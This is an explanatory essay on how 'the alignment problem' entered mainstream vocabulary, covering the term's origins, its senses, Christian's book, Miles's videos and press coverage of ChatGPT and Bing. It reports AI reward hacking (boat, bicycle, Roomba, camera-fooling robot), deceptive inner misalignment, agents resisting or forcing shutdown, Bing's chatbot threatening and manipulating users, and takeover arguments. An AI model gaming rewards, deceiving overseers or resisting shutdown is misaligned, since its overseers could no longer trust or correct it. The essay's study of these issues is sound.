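# How "the alignment problem" entered mainstream vocabulary, 2020–2023

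## Where the term came from and what specialists meant by it

The alignment problem is the difficulty of making an AI system pursue what people intend or value. Designers usually give a system a measurable target, which it can hit in ways that nobody wanted. "AI safety" is a broader label for work to prevent any kind of harm from AI, from accidents to catastrophe. Until about 2020, "alignment" in this sense was a specialists' word. By 2023 it had reached newspapers and general readers through Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem*, online videos, and the public argument about AI after ChatGPT's release.

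The concern behind the term dates back decades before the term itself. In a podcast interview, The {Closed} Session's *AI Alignment with Brian Christian of 'The Alignment Problem'*, Christian traced it to Norbert Wiener of MIT. Wiener warned in the 1960s, when learning programs could barely play checkers, that people risk disaster if they give a machine a purpose other than the one they truly desire. In the 2000s, the few people working on the problem usually called it "Friendly AI". Burden et al. (2023), in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, attribute the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. Yudkowsky defined a Friendly AI as one that is generally benevolent and on the whole acts to humanity's benefit. The institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2012, and its staff adopted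 a new name for the problem in 2014.

### From "Friendly AI" to "alignment"

In November 2014 the online magazine Edge ran a discussion of whether fears about AI made sense. Jaron Lanier opened it with *The Myth Of AI*, which compared belief in AI to a religion whose economic benefits go to an elite. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, wrote a reply that took the danger seriously.

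Russell argued that AI research tries to build machines that make better decisions, where "better" means a higher expected score on a utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes that the human designer supplies. That function may not match the values of the human race, which are very hard to pin down. A capable machine will also tend to protect itself and gather resources, because both help it finish whatever task it has. Russell added, from the mathematics of optimisation, that if a system can adjust *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the remaining *n* − *k* to extreme values. If people care about one of those, the solution may be terrible. A hypothetical car that optimises only travel time, for example, will give up any amount of its passengers' comfort to save a second. Russell wanted the field to change its goal from pure intelligence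 to intelligence provably aligned with human values. He called this task "the value alignment problem" and thought it would arise even for fairly unintelligent machines that work around people.

MIRI's staff were rewriting their research agenda during the same weeks. Rob Bensinger of MIRI later wrote that the drafts still used "Friendly AI" on 23 October 2014 and used "aligned AI" by 20 November. He also recalled that Russell suggested the term to MIRI that year, before anyone used it publicly, though this rests on memory and is less certain than the draft dates. According to Bensinger, MIRI deliberately left out "value" because its staff did not want readers to think that teaching a machine human values was the whole problem. "Friendly" had given a similar impression.

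MIRI announced its technical research agenda on 23 December in *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). In *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) asked how to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals people give it, how to specify beneficial goals formally, and how to make the agent cooperate while its programmers correct their mistakes. They reserved the word "aligned" for a "smarter-than-human system that reliably pursues beneficial goals". Their warning example involved a much simpler system. Two researchers had set a genetic algorithm, a program that searches by trial and selection, to design an oscillator. The algorithm turned the tracks of a circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers.

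The new name, "alignment", took a few years to settle. Paul Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, explained that he had first used "the AI control problem", a phrase he took from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, but dropped it after some people objected. In April 2018 Rohin Shah began the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of new research, and in July the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion, opened. Wikipedia's editors renamed their section on "motivation control" to "alignment" in April 2020, six months before Christian's book appeared. Russell, by contrast, tried "provably beneficial AI" and then settled on "the problem of control", which he put in the subtitle of his 2019 book.

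### Rival accounts of the word's source

It is unclear whether Russell coined the phrase. *AI alignment*, a wiki entry from Arbital, a site for explaining technical ideas, credits him with "value alignment problem". But a commenter on an online forum reported asking Russell at an event and hearing that he had not coined the name. This account is second-hand, and Russell could have popularized the phrase even if he did not invent it.

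Daniel Shapiro and Ross Shachter had already written about "value alignment" between a user and a software agent in a 2002 conference paper, twelve years before Russell's reply to Lanier. Russell may have picked up the phrase there, but nobody has produced evidence that he did. Few people read the paper, which had 18 citations about two decades later, by one count.

The account that reached the largest audience traces the term to economics. It appears in the episode notes for *Is A.I. the Problem?*, Ezra Klein's New York Times podcast conversation with Brian Christian, first recorded in June 2021. According to the notes, economists used "alignment problem" to describe how systems and incentives often fail to match their creators' goals. The notes cite no economist or text. *Brian Christian on the alignment problem* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), Christian's other long interview that year, includes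 a section on terminology, but there he explains machine learning, neural networks and Q-learning and does not discuss "alignment".

Economists already studied misalignment in what they call principal–agent problems, where one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) whose interests differ, and no contract can cover every situation. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield (2019) called misalignment between principal and agent a core focus of economic analysis and looked to the theory of incomplete contracts for help with AI. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) still uses the principal–agent framework to ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and at what cost. Christiano has recalled that in 2017 Bensinger urged him to use "AI alignment" as a name for what Bostrom called the second principal–agent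 problem, the one between developers and the AI they build. Economics thus helped specialists frame the problem, but the claim that the word itself came from economics remains unproven.

Sociology has a similar but weaker claim to the term. *Interpersonal and socio-cultural alignment*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, points to "Aligning actions", a 1976 article by Randall Stokes and John Hewitt about the apologies, excuses and disclaimers people use to repair a gap between what they have done and what their culture expects. The blogger thought this was exactly the sense of "alignment" used for AI, but he looked for a citation in a 2016 talk by Yudkowsky and found none. He supposed that Yudkowsky had simply taken a word already common in intellectual discourse. That also seems the most likely explanation for MIRI, whose earlier papers occasionally described an AI as "aligned with"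 human values, as one wording among several, before anyone treated the word as a technical term.

### Four senses of the word

By 2020 specialists were using "alignment" in at least four senses, and without a definition readers could not tell which one a writer meant.

**Intent alignment** is what Christiano means by "alignment." An AI, A, is aligned with its operator, H, if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." On the podcast AXRP in 2021, he described the stereotypical misaligned system as one at cross purposes with humanity, which wants many paperclips while people want to flourish.

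Christiano calls an AI, A, aligned with a person, H, if A is trying to do what H wants. He compares A to a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to do what H wants, but who can still misunderstand an instruction, overlook a side effect or be ignorant of H's tastes. Suppose A buys apples because it believes H likes them, when H actually prefers oranges. A is still aligned, because it was trying to do what H wants. More knowledge would make A a better assistant, but not a more aligned one. In philosophers' terms, Christiano reads "what H wants" *de dicto* (A aims at whatever H wants) rather than *de re* (A aims at oranges, the thing H in fact wants).

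A chatbot that tells a traveller the wrong departure time because it learned from an old timetable has failed its user, but it is not misaligned in this sense, because the fault lies in its information. It would be misaligned if it had the right time and gave the wrong one to keep the traveller talking. The two cases look identical to the traveller, which makes intent alignment hard to observe. Christiano conceded that his definition was "extremely imprecise" and that it was unclear how to apply words like "motive" to a machine at all. He rejected the idea that a system wants whatever its training rewarded, pointing out that evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, yet few of them aim to reproduce as much as possible.

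**Value alignment** requires a system to act in accordance with human values, not only with instructions. Burden et al. call a system aligned if it behaves according to the values of a particular entity, which may be a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. If a user asks for help with a letter that will cheat an elderly relative out of her savings, an assistant perfectly aligned with the user's intent would write it, while one aligned with the values of humanity as a whole would refuse.

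The two standards also differ in harmless cases. A question on the Alignment Forum, *What term do people use for the definition of alignment* in which an AI pursues a person's goals, gives the example of an employer who wants their parents well cared for but does not intend an employee to look after them. An employee who did only the assigned work would satisfy Christiano's definition but would not be pursuing one of the employer's goals.

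Value alignment also requires finding out what the values are. In a piece for Edge, Russell suggested that machines might infer them from behaviour through inverse reinforcement learning. For example, a household robot might watch its owner make coffee in the morning and work out that coffee is desirable in some circumstances. The robot would learn what the owner values so that it could help bring it about, without coming to want coffee itself. Christiano had once used "the alignment problem" for this larger project of building AI that shares human values. He recalls moving the name to the narrower one in 2017, and his 2018 post explained the change. He thought that questions about which values are right were less urgent and would probably need quite different techniques.

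**Alignment as the name of a field** covers all the technical work meant to prevent an AI catastrophe. The Arbital entry *AI alignment* defines the field as the study of how to develop advanced machine intelligences "such that running them produces good outcomes in the real world". It compares the task to pointing a rocket in a direction once the rocket exists. The entry even includes estimating how quickly an AI might gain capability, so a researcher can work on alignment in this sense without working on a system's goals.

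Burden et al. summarise a result by Nate Soares and colleagues on the puzzle of the shutdown button, which concerns an agent that maximises a utility function and has an off switch. If the function scores shutdown too low, the agent will resist anyone who tries to switch it off. If it scores shutdown too high, the agent will force its overseers to press the switch. If designers balance the scores so that the agent is indifferent to shutdown, it has reason to take large risks and to force a shutdown in all but the best outcomes. Christiano objected that defining alignment by good outcomes would include almost anyone who works on AI, since most of them believe their work does some good.

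**Alignment training** is the most practical sense and the one closest to the products that people use. It means further training that makes a language model follow instructions and avoid unwanted output. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Christian explained on The {Closed} Session roughly in this order:

1. Developers train a model on a vast amount of text to predict the next word. The result can continue almost any document, including the false and hateful ones that the internet contains.
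2. Contract workers look at pairs of outputs from the model and pick the one they like better, whether for its grammar, its tone or its truth.
3. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. It gives each output a score, much like the Elo rating of a chess player.
4. Developers retrain the original model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

In the common version of the third step, if one output scores *d* points more than another, the reward model predicts that a worker will prefer it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the workers' choices. After tens of thousands of comparisons, the reward model can rate outputs that no worker has seen.

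OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT paper supported the use of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The company's evaluators preferred answers from an RLHF-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The phrase "to align a model" soon came to describe this kind of work. In the National Academies' *The Human Implications of AI with Brian Christian*, for instance, Christian describes RLHF and Constitutional AI, a related method based on written principles, as techniques developers have used to align ChatGPT and Claude.

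The evaluators measured preference, which is different from both intent and values. A worker can prefer a fluent false answer to a clumsy true one, and the reward model will then learn the same preference. One of the hosts of The {Closed} Session suggested that RLHF creates another alignment problem because the model is now trained to satisfy its focus group, and Christian agreed.

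## Brian Christian's book and Robert Miles's videos

Brian Christian and Robert Miles both explained the alignment problem to outsiders before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Christian, a nonfiction author who had studied computer science and philosophy, used the phrase as the title of a book. Miles, a computer science graduate, made YouTube videos about the problem. They chose different examples, and a newcomer would get a different idea of the problem from each.

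### The three parts of *The Alignment Problem*

W. W. Norton published Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem* in October 2020. The book draws on four years of research and about a hundred interviews with machine-learning researchers, according to *Brown CS Alum Brian Christian's Third Book Addresses Machine Learning* (Polhemus, 2020). Its official description defines the problem broadly, as one that starts when the systems people try to teach will not "do what we want or what we expect", with risks that range from the ethical to the existential (Christian, 2020).

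The first part, Prophecy, is about programs that classify and predict. In one case, from June 2015, Jacky Alciné, a Black software developer, found that Google Photos had labelled pictures of him and a friend "gorillas". Google apologised and blocked the label, so the program stopped labelling real gorillas too. Prophecy also covers biased hiring software and COMPAS, a score that some US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend.

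The book's second part, "Agency," covers reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and learns which ones earn points. It is hard to write rewards that produce the intended behavior. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there indefinitely, catching fire and ramming other boats, without finishing the race. It scored about 20% higher than the average human player.

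Christian's favourite example, which he described to Wiblin and Harris, comes from Danish researchers in the 1990s who wanted a program to ride a virtual bicycle to a destination. A reward for arriving would have been useless at first, because the program would almost never arrive by chance, so they added points for progress towards the goal. After a long weekend they found it riding in circles as fast as it could. It earned points on the half of each circle that brought it closer to the destination and lost none on the other half.

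If the circle goes ten metres towards the goal and ten metres back, and each metre of progress earns a point, each lap earns ten points. With the repair, each metre of retreat loses a point, so a lap earns zero. Stuart Russell and colleagues worked out a general version in the 1990s. The designer gives every state *s* a value Φ(*s*) and adds a bonus of Φ(new state) − Φ(old state) for each move. These bonuses cancel around any closed loop, so riding in circles gains nothing. The boat could gain by repeating its loop because its targets gave points on every pass. Christian compared designing rewards to whack-a-mole, since each repair tends to expose another fault.

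The third part, Normativity, covers programs that learn what people want by imitating them or inferring their goals. In one experiment, people watched pairs of clips of a simulated robot and picked the one that looked more like a backflip. After about an hour of this, the robot could do backflips, although nobody had written down what a backflip was. The experiment was a forerunner of RLHF, so a reader in 2020 could learn the principle behind ChatGPT's training two years before its release. Christian was also impressed by inverse reward design, a proposal from Berkeley. A system built this way treats even an explicit reward only as evidence of what its designer wants, and it checks with people in situations the designer had not foreseen.

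### Why Christian put bias and future AI under one name

When Christian began working full-time on the book in 2016, he saw two separate warnings. Nick Bostrom had warned in *Superintelligence* about the long-term dangers of AI, and Cathy O'Neil had warned in *Weapons of Math Destruction* about harmful software already in use. That summer, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" turned abstract worries into machine-learning research tasks, and the news organisation ProPublica published an investigation of COMPAS. Christian suspected that the people working on fairness and those working on safety shared one project, making machine-learning systems do what people want. He thought this applied to a parole formula with six parameters as much as to a language model with 100 billion.

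About half of the people Christian put this to disagreed. Dario Amodei, lead author of "Concrete Problems", agreed with him and thought the two sets of problems were closely related even at a technical level. Christian later felt that opinion had shifted toward his view, though he is not a neutral judge of that.

Christian's best evidence for a technical link is a 2018 accident in which an Uber test car killed a woman walking a bicycle across a road. The car's software kept switching between classifying her as a "cyclist" and a "pedestrian", and it recalculated her path from scratch with each switch. As far as Christian understood, the training data contained no jaywalkers, and this gap contributed to her death. He compared it with Google Photos, whose training data had also left out part of the world.

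Christian also wanted to persuade readers, and he called the first third of the book "an on-ramp" for people who had never thought seriously about AI safety. Someone who has read about a person jailed because a program learned from the wrong data can then imagine the same sort of failure in a far more powerful system. He thought the field could stop using thought experiments such as the AI that turns everything into paperclips, because it now had real failures to point to.

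This made the phrase much easier to understand, but it also let readers avoid an argument about catastrophic risk. Christian told Wiblin and Harris that he preferred to persuade "by osmosis" and had little interest in interviewing people who thought general AI was impossible or a century away. Biased software shows that systems can fail in ways their makers did not intend. The claim that later systems will fail in the same way on a catastrophic scale goes further, and interviews with those skeptics would have tested it.

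### What a specialist could object to

If alignment means intent alignment, as it does for Paul Christiano, Google Photos is a poor example. The engineers wanted correct labels, and the training rewarded them. The program labeled photos badly because its training data had too few pictures of Black people, and better data would have helped. The boat is a much better example. More data about the course would not have sent the agent to the finish line, because the lagoon gave a higher reward.

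ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the COMPAS score had marked Black people as higher risk almost twice as often as white people. The company that sold it replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending in both groups. Both claims can be true. In a made-up example with two groups of 100 people, 50 people in the first group and 20 in the second will reoffend. A tool flags 50 people in the first group, 40 of them correctly, and 20 in the second, 16 of them correctly. In both groups, 80% of flags are correct and the tool identifies 80% of reoffenders. Yet it wrongly flags 10 of the 50 people who will not reoffend in the first group (20%) and only 4 of the 80 in the second (5%).

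When two groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect tool can make its flags equally reliable for both and also give both the same rates of false positives and false negatives, so somebody has to choose which standard matters more. The boat agent's designers agreed on what they wanted but failed to specify it, whereas the dispute over COMPAS was about what the goal should be. The term "value alignment" can cover both cases, but a researcher working on the boat's problem may not be able to help a court.

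Christian stretched the phrase further when he told Harris and the host, Robert Wiblin, that climate change and inequality are alignment problems too. He argued that societies chose targets, such as quarterly profits or GDP per head, which track what people care about for a while and then stop. Wiblin thought this was only an analogy. He said people have long known that maximising profit harms the climate, and the harm continues because some groups benefit and the others cannot coordinate against them. Christian first answered that the cases were "maybe more than analogous", then conceded that Wiblin's point was "totally fair". The objection seems right to me in one respect that matters for the word, because a better-specified goal would have fixed the boat race but would not settle a conflict of interests.

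 Christian had planned a tenth chapter on people with conflicting preferences, but he ran out of time and space.

### Reviews and the Klein interview

Early readers described the book in quite different ways. O'Neil, in a comment that Christian quotes on his website, praised it as a survey of "the 'AI fairness' community". The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), the Berkeley research centre that Russell leads, announced it as a chronicle of technical AI safety. CHAI's *Brian Christian Publishes The Alignment Problem* (2020) lists sixteen CHAI researchers whose work appears in the book and does not mention bias. Christian is affiliated with the centre, so the notice is not an independent review, but the contrast suggests that each camp saw its own subject in the title. A reader commenting on Astral Codex Ten, a blog popular with people who worry about AI risk, recommended the book because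 it links long-term concerns to problems in current systems.

The book won an Excellence in Science Communication Award from the National Academies and was a finalist for the Los Angeles Times science and technology prize. In 2024 The New York Times listed it among the five best books about AI, according to Polhemus's notice.

Ezra Klein probably gave the phrase its largest audience in these years. He called the book the best he had read on the key technical and moral questions of AI, and he interviewed Christian for his New York Times podcast on 4 June 2021, in an episode titled "If 'All Models Are Wrong,' Why Do We Give Them ..." According to CHAI's *Brian Christian on The Ezra Klein Show*, the topics included regulation, how governments and companies use machine learning, and how AI reflects social inequality. These topics are closer to those of Prophecy than to the fear of a machine beyond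 human control.

The podcast reran the conversation in December 2022, weeks after ChatGPT's release, under the title *Is A.I. the Problem?* Listeners who then bought the book found little about chatbots. Christian had delivered the manuscript in October 2019, about three years before ChatGPT came out, and its chapters on language deal mostly with word embeddings, an older technique that represents each word as a list of numbers.

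### Robert Miles and inner misalignment

Miles studied at the University of Nottingham and began to take AI safety seriously through Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings. He first appeared on Computerphile, a YouTube channel on which computer scientists explain their subject. One of his early examples there was a stamp-collecting machine with an internet connection and a perfect model of the world, which picks the actions that lead to the most stamps. It might start by buying stamps online, but it would eventually turn everything it could reach into stamps, including people. In 2017 he made a series for the channel about how AI systems might cheat and escape control. Computerphile's *Ai Will Try to Cheat & Escape (aka Rob Miles was Right!)* (2025) returned to those ideas after researchers reported signs of similar behaviour in language models.

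Miles's own channel, Robert Miles AI Safety, uses the broader term in its name. Interviewers used "AI safety" and "alignment" almost interchangeably. The notes to Clearer Thinking's *AI Safety and Solutions (with Robert Miles)* (2021), for example, include the question of why "AI safety (or alignment)" is a problem. But Miles used the narrower term in the title of a February 2021 video, *The OTHER AI Alignment Problem*. It explains inner misalignment, in which a trained system ends up pursuing a goal other than the one it was trained on. The idea comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), a paper by Evan Hubinger and four colleagues.

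The explanation starts with how developers train these systems. They choose a loss function, which scores the network's errors, and an automatic procedure called gradient descent adjusts the network's parameters to improve the score. Gradient descent keeps whatever performs well, but it does not write the loss function into the network as a goal.

Sometimes a program that performs well itself searches through possible actions for those that score highly by some internal standard. The paper calls such a program a mesa-optimizer and its internal standard the mesa-objective. Simple programs may not be mesa-optimizers. When a program is one, Hubinger explained on AXRP, there are two problems. Outer alignment means matching the loss function to what people want, and inner alignment means matching the mesa-objective to the loss function.

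A maze example shows how the second match can fail. Suppose developers reward a program for reaching the exit, and every exit in the training mazes has a green sign. "Go to the exit" and "go to the green thing" then produce the same moves, so training rewards both goals equally. If the program has learned the second goal, nobody will notice until it enters a maze with a grey exit sign and a green apple in a corner, where it will steer skilfully to the apple.

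The boat race is a failure of outer alignment because the score was wrong. In the maze, the developers rewarded exactly what they wanted, but the program still learned a different goal. Google Photos fits neither description well, since a program that only labels pictures need not have a goal. *Mesa optimization explain it like I'm 10 edition*, a forum post that borrows a picture from Miles's video, calls outer alignment the classic problem. Most of Christian's examples involve outer alignment or faulty data, so Miles introduced his viewers to a part of the specialists' concern that the book's readers would barely have encountered.

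Miles's videos also give more room to deception than Christian's book, which mentions it only briefly. A program that knows it is in training could head for the exit to avoid correction and go after green things later. Christian told Wiblin and Harris that he worried more, for the time being, about systems that say or do whatever works. His example was a robot at OpenAI that was supposed to move an object to a point in space but put it where it only looked right to the camera. He thought deception was "waiting for us at the end of that road".

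### Counting viewers

By March 2024, Miles's channel had 145,000 subscribers and its most popular video had about 600,000 views, according to Pour (2024), in *Education & advocacy for AI safety w/ Rob Miles (YouTube host)*. The video cannot have had more views before ChatGPT's release, and the channel probably had fewer subscribers then.

In September 2025, Marcus Abramovitch's *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* tried to estimate what such videos achieve for their cost. Abramovitch multiplied views by video length and by the share of each video that people watch, which he usually assumed was a third. He then multiplied the resulting minutes by three ratings, for audience quality, how well the message comes across, and how far he agreed with it. For Miles, he estimated 31.6 million viewer-minutes at a cost of $1 million, or about 32 minutes per dollar before applying the ratings.

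Miles disputed both numbers in the comments on the forum copy of the post, *How cost effective are AI safety YouTubers*. He put his funding at about $300,000, a figure he got from an AI research tool because he hadn't kept good records. YouTube's data showed 46.4 million minutes of watch time for his channel, and he estimated another 97.3 million for his Computerphile videos, which Abramovitch had left out. He estimated that the post understated his cost-effectiveness by a factor of 12.5 to 14.8. His correction to the watch time is well founded, at least for his own channel. His correction to the cost is partly a disagreement about what to count, since Abramovitch had meant to include the income Miles gave up.

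The ratings are even less reliable. Abramovitch weighted a minute watched by Miles's audience at twelve times a minute watched by an average person, partly because everyone he asked to name an AI safety YouTuber named Miles first. He had asked roughly 50 people, mostly at gatherings in San Francisco, and acknowledged that this tilted the sample towards AI safety. Three told him they worked in the field because of the videos. This is decent evidence that Miles influenced some future specialists, but it is little evidence of how he affected the general public.

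*Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos*, a reply to the estimate, objected that viewer-minutes are the wrong measure if the aim is to get people to act. Martin Percy pointed out that YouTube provides no data on whether viewers understood a video or changed their beliefs. The lack of such data also affects any claim that the videos spread the term. A million views may include many repeat visits by people who already knew it, and a viewer can follow the stamp collector example without remembering what the problem is called.

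Surveys can come closer to measuring such effects. The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that informs the public about such risks, commented on Abramovitch's post that it had surveyed people about its own media work. On average, 22% came to see AI as an existential risk and still did later. A similar survey would test Miles's effect on vocabulary by asking viewers to define "alignment" before and after one of his videos.

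## Press coverage after ChatGPT and the 2023 statements on extinction risk

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and in January it reached 100 million monthly users, according to TIME's *The AI Arms Race Is Changing Everything* (2023). Brian Christian and Robert Miles had used boat races and mazes to show how machines go wrong, but journalists could now point to a product that many of their readers had tried. Some described its faults as an alignment problem, as specialists did, and others described the danger without using that term.

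### Melanie Mitchell's objection

On 13 December, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explained the term in Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* She did not mention ChatGPT and began instead with an old computer that had a command called DWIM ("Do What I Mean"), which guessed what the user had intended by a faulty instruction. She wrote that AI alignment is the modern form of that problem, because people give machines ambiguous or mistaken instructions and want the machines to do what the people mean. One programmer wanted his Roomba to stop bumping into furniture, so he connected it to a neural network that rewarded speed and penalised collisions of the front bumper, and the Roomba drove backwards everywhere. *The case for slowing down AI*, a 2023 article, has the heading "You get what you ask for, not what you want",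 which puts the same idea more bluntly.

Alignment researchers see an existential risk in such stories, and Mitchell set out their reasoning as Nick Bostrom gave it in *Superintelligence*. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. An intelligent agent will also tend to protect itself and gather resources whatever its goal, as Stuart Russell had also argued in 2014. On this reasoning, a machine far more capable than people, told to make as many paper clips as possible, would take over the world's resources to do so.

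Mitchell rejected the view of intelligence behind this argument. People who make it, she wrote, imagine a machine that outdoes humans at every mental task yet has no goals until someone inserts one. She found nothing in psychology or neuroscience to support that. In humans, intelligence depends on goals, a sense of self and a particular culture, so a generally intelligent machine would probably have to develop its goals through its own upbringing. She argued that nobody can even define the alignment problem until science explains how far intelligence can be separated from the rest of a mind.

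A defender of Bostrom can accept much of this. The orthogonality thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and it would hold even if engineers could never insert a goal directly. If goals emerge from training instead, developers have less control over them, which is the worry behind inner misalignment. Growing up among people would not guarantee decent goals either, since people raised in the same culture can want terrible things.

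Mitchell's objection is stronger against the paper-clip machine. A system clever enough to outwit humanity would surely know that its makers did not want the planet turned into paper clips. Defenders of the example have to reply that a machine could know what people want without wanting it too. The reply is sound, but it doesn't establish how likely such a machine is.

Mitchell also doubted Christian's suggestion that the method behind the simulated robot's backflip might one day teach a machine "kindness". She pointed out that even truthfulness is complicated, because people sometimes want an assistant to withhold the truth to protect someone's privacy or safety. Christian saw people working on bias and people working on future AI as sharing one project, but Mitchell saw little overlap between the two communities and "something of an AI culture war" between them.

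### Bing's chatbot

In early February 2023 Microsoft gave a small group of testers a version of its Bing search engine with a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology. In *A Conversation With Bing’s Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*, the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose (2023) described talking to the chatbot for two hours on the evening of Valentine's Day. When Roose asked about its "shadow self", Carl Jung's term for the part of the mind that people repress, the chatbot listed wishes that included being free, powerful and alive. After about an hour it said that its name was Sydney and that it loved him. It told him he was unhappily married and kept saying so when he tried to change the subject. When he asked for help buying a rake, it helped him and then said again that it loved him.

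Roose never used the word "alignment" in the column, though he explained another technical term, "hallucination", for a model's tendency to make up facts. He had come to worry less about factual errors than about such systems learning to persuade people to do harmful things. He also feared that they might eventually carry out dangerous acts of their own.

Other writers explicitly connected the chatbot's behaviour to alignment. *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*, a forum post popular with specialists, collected examples such as an argument in which the chatbot insisted the year was 2022. *Bing’s New AI Assistant Went Rogue*, in the conservative magazine The American Spectator, welcomed the bad behaviour because it brought "the previously overlooked issue of alignment to the forefront". The magazine's writer saw no immediate existential threat in Bing but hoped the episode would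 push researchers and policymakers towards AI safety.

The fullest explanation appeared in TIME's *The New AI-Powered Bing Is Threatening Users. That's No Laughing Matter*. Marvin von Hagen, a German student, got the chatbot to reveal its rules and posted them on Twitter. When he asked it five days later what it knew about him, it called him a "potential threat to my integrity and confidentiality". Von Hagen hoped his experience would draw attention to the task of "aligning" AI to human values. The article also reported that OpenAI was already "aligning" its tools with RLHF, and compared the method to training a dog with treats.

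A reader could easily conclude from this that RLHF was meant to solve the whole problem and had failed. The article also described the method as reducing bad "thought processes", although the reward model scores only what the program writes. Connor Leahy, who ran the AI safety company Conjecture, made a similar point in the article, calling the training "a nice little mask" with a smiley face on an alien system. He expected systems like Bing to become "existentially dangerous". He was not a neutral source, since his company worked on that danger, but the article quoted nobody who disagreed with him.

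*Time*'s cover story on the AI race went online on 16 February, the same day as Roose's column. In a newsletter introducing it, Chow and Perrigo (2023) compared AI with cryptocurrency and social media and asked whether AI companies were learning from those industries' failures. They told readers to be at least as concerned as excited, but did not mention alignment. *Are we racing toward AI catastrophe?* (2023), published by Vox's Future Perfect section, connected the race with alignment. It expressed optimism that engineers who could see "the problem of alignment" clearly would want to solve it, since nobody wants to deploy a system that kills everyone, but also fear that competition would get in the way.

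### Ezra Klein's two columns

Ezra Klein, who had interviewed Christian for his podcast in 2021, offered a less frightening reading of the Bing conversation in *The Imminent Danger of A.I. Is One We're Not Talking About*, published on 26 February (Klein, 2023). In Klein's view, Roose had wanted something weird, and a system built to predict text had drawn on the many stories people have written about sinister machines. He suggested that this might be a case of "Sydney understanding Roose perfectly".

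Klein's explanation fits the first hour of the conversation better than the second. Roose had asked the chatbot about its shadow self, but he hadn't asked it to declare its love for him, and he repeatedly tried to get it to stop. Still, Klein had noticed something that the headlines about a misaligned chatbot left out. A system can only be aligned with someone, and Microsoft wanted a polite search assistant while Roose wanted a good story.

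Klein defined alignment as the question of how to get algorithms "to do what we want them to do", citing the paper-clip machine as the standard example. He then raised a more banal and perhaps more pressing alignment problem: "Who will these machines serve?" Search made money through advertising, which is persuasion. Klein was less afraid of Sydney than of a Bing that knew a great deal about him and coolly manipulated him for whichever advertiser paid the most. He thought a chatbot with a monthly fee might serve its users better, but he doubted that the market would adopt that model on its own, because advertising-funded systems could collect more data and so improve faster. Portside, a left-wing website, republished the column under the headline *Is Fear of AI Really Fear of Capitalism?*, which put this argument first.

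Unlike the paper-clip machine, which does harm because its makers fail to control it, the manipulative Bing that Klein feared would do harm by serving Microsoft's aims. A better technique for making AI follow its operator's intentions would make it more effective. Research on intent alignment therefore offers no protection against this nearer danger, which Klein thought governments would have to address through regulation.

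Two weeks later, Klein wrote about extinction in *This Changes Everything* (12 March 2023), where "alignment" occurs only in the name of the Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano had founded. Klein compared AI developers to people casting spells who do not know what will come through the portal. His main evidence was a 2022 survey in which AI experts gave a median probability of 10% that humans' inability to control future AI would cause extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment.

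AI Impacts, which ran the survey, also asked about extinction or disempowerment from AI advances in general, and the median answer was 5%. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so the estimate for it should not have been higher. Different respondents answered the two questions, which may account for the gap, but the gap suggests that the estimates were rough.

Klein's podcast, The Ezra Klein Show, shows the same pattern. The summary of *Freaked Out?*, his March interview with the journalist Kelsey Piper, mentions AI's "goals" and disasters that might be "truly catastrophic", but not alignment. The notes to another episode that month, in which Klein explained how he had reached his views, recommended the older interview as "Brian Christian on the alignment problem".

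### The pause letter and Yudkowsky's reply

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, dated its open letter 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. Newspapers reported the letter widely the following week. The signatories called on AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. Those who signed included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. Business Insider counted 1,125 names in an early report.

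The letter warned of propaganda, lost jobs, nonhuman minds that might "replace us" and "loss of control of our civilization". The word "aligned" appears once in the main text, in a list of qualities that AI research should aim for: "accurate, safe, interpretable, transparent, robust, aligned, trustworthy, and loyal". The letter doesn't explain how "aligned" differs from "safe" or "loyal", so someone who read only the main text would have learned almost nothing about alignment. The phrase "the alignment problem" occurs only in the notes, in the titles of Christian's book and of a research paper.

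Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. In a *Time* essay published on 29 March, Yudkowsky (2023), in *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough–We Need to Shut It All Down*, argued that the most likely result of building a superhuman AI under current conditions was that "literally everyone on Earth will die". His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody knows how to make an AI care about people, or about sentient life in general. Developers cannot read the "giant inscrutable arrays" of numbers inside their systems.
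2. An AI that does not care about people will use them, and everything they depend on, as material for its own ends.
3. If it is much more intelligent than humans, they will lose any conflict with it.
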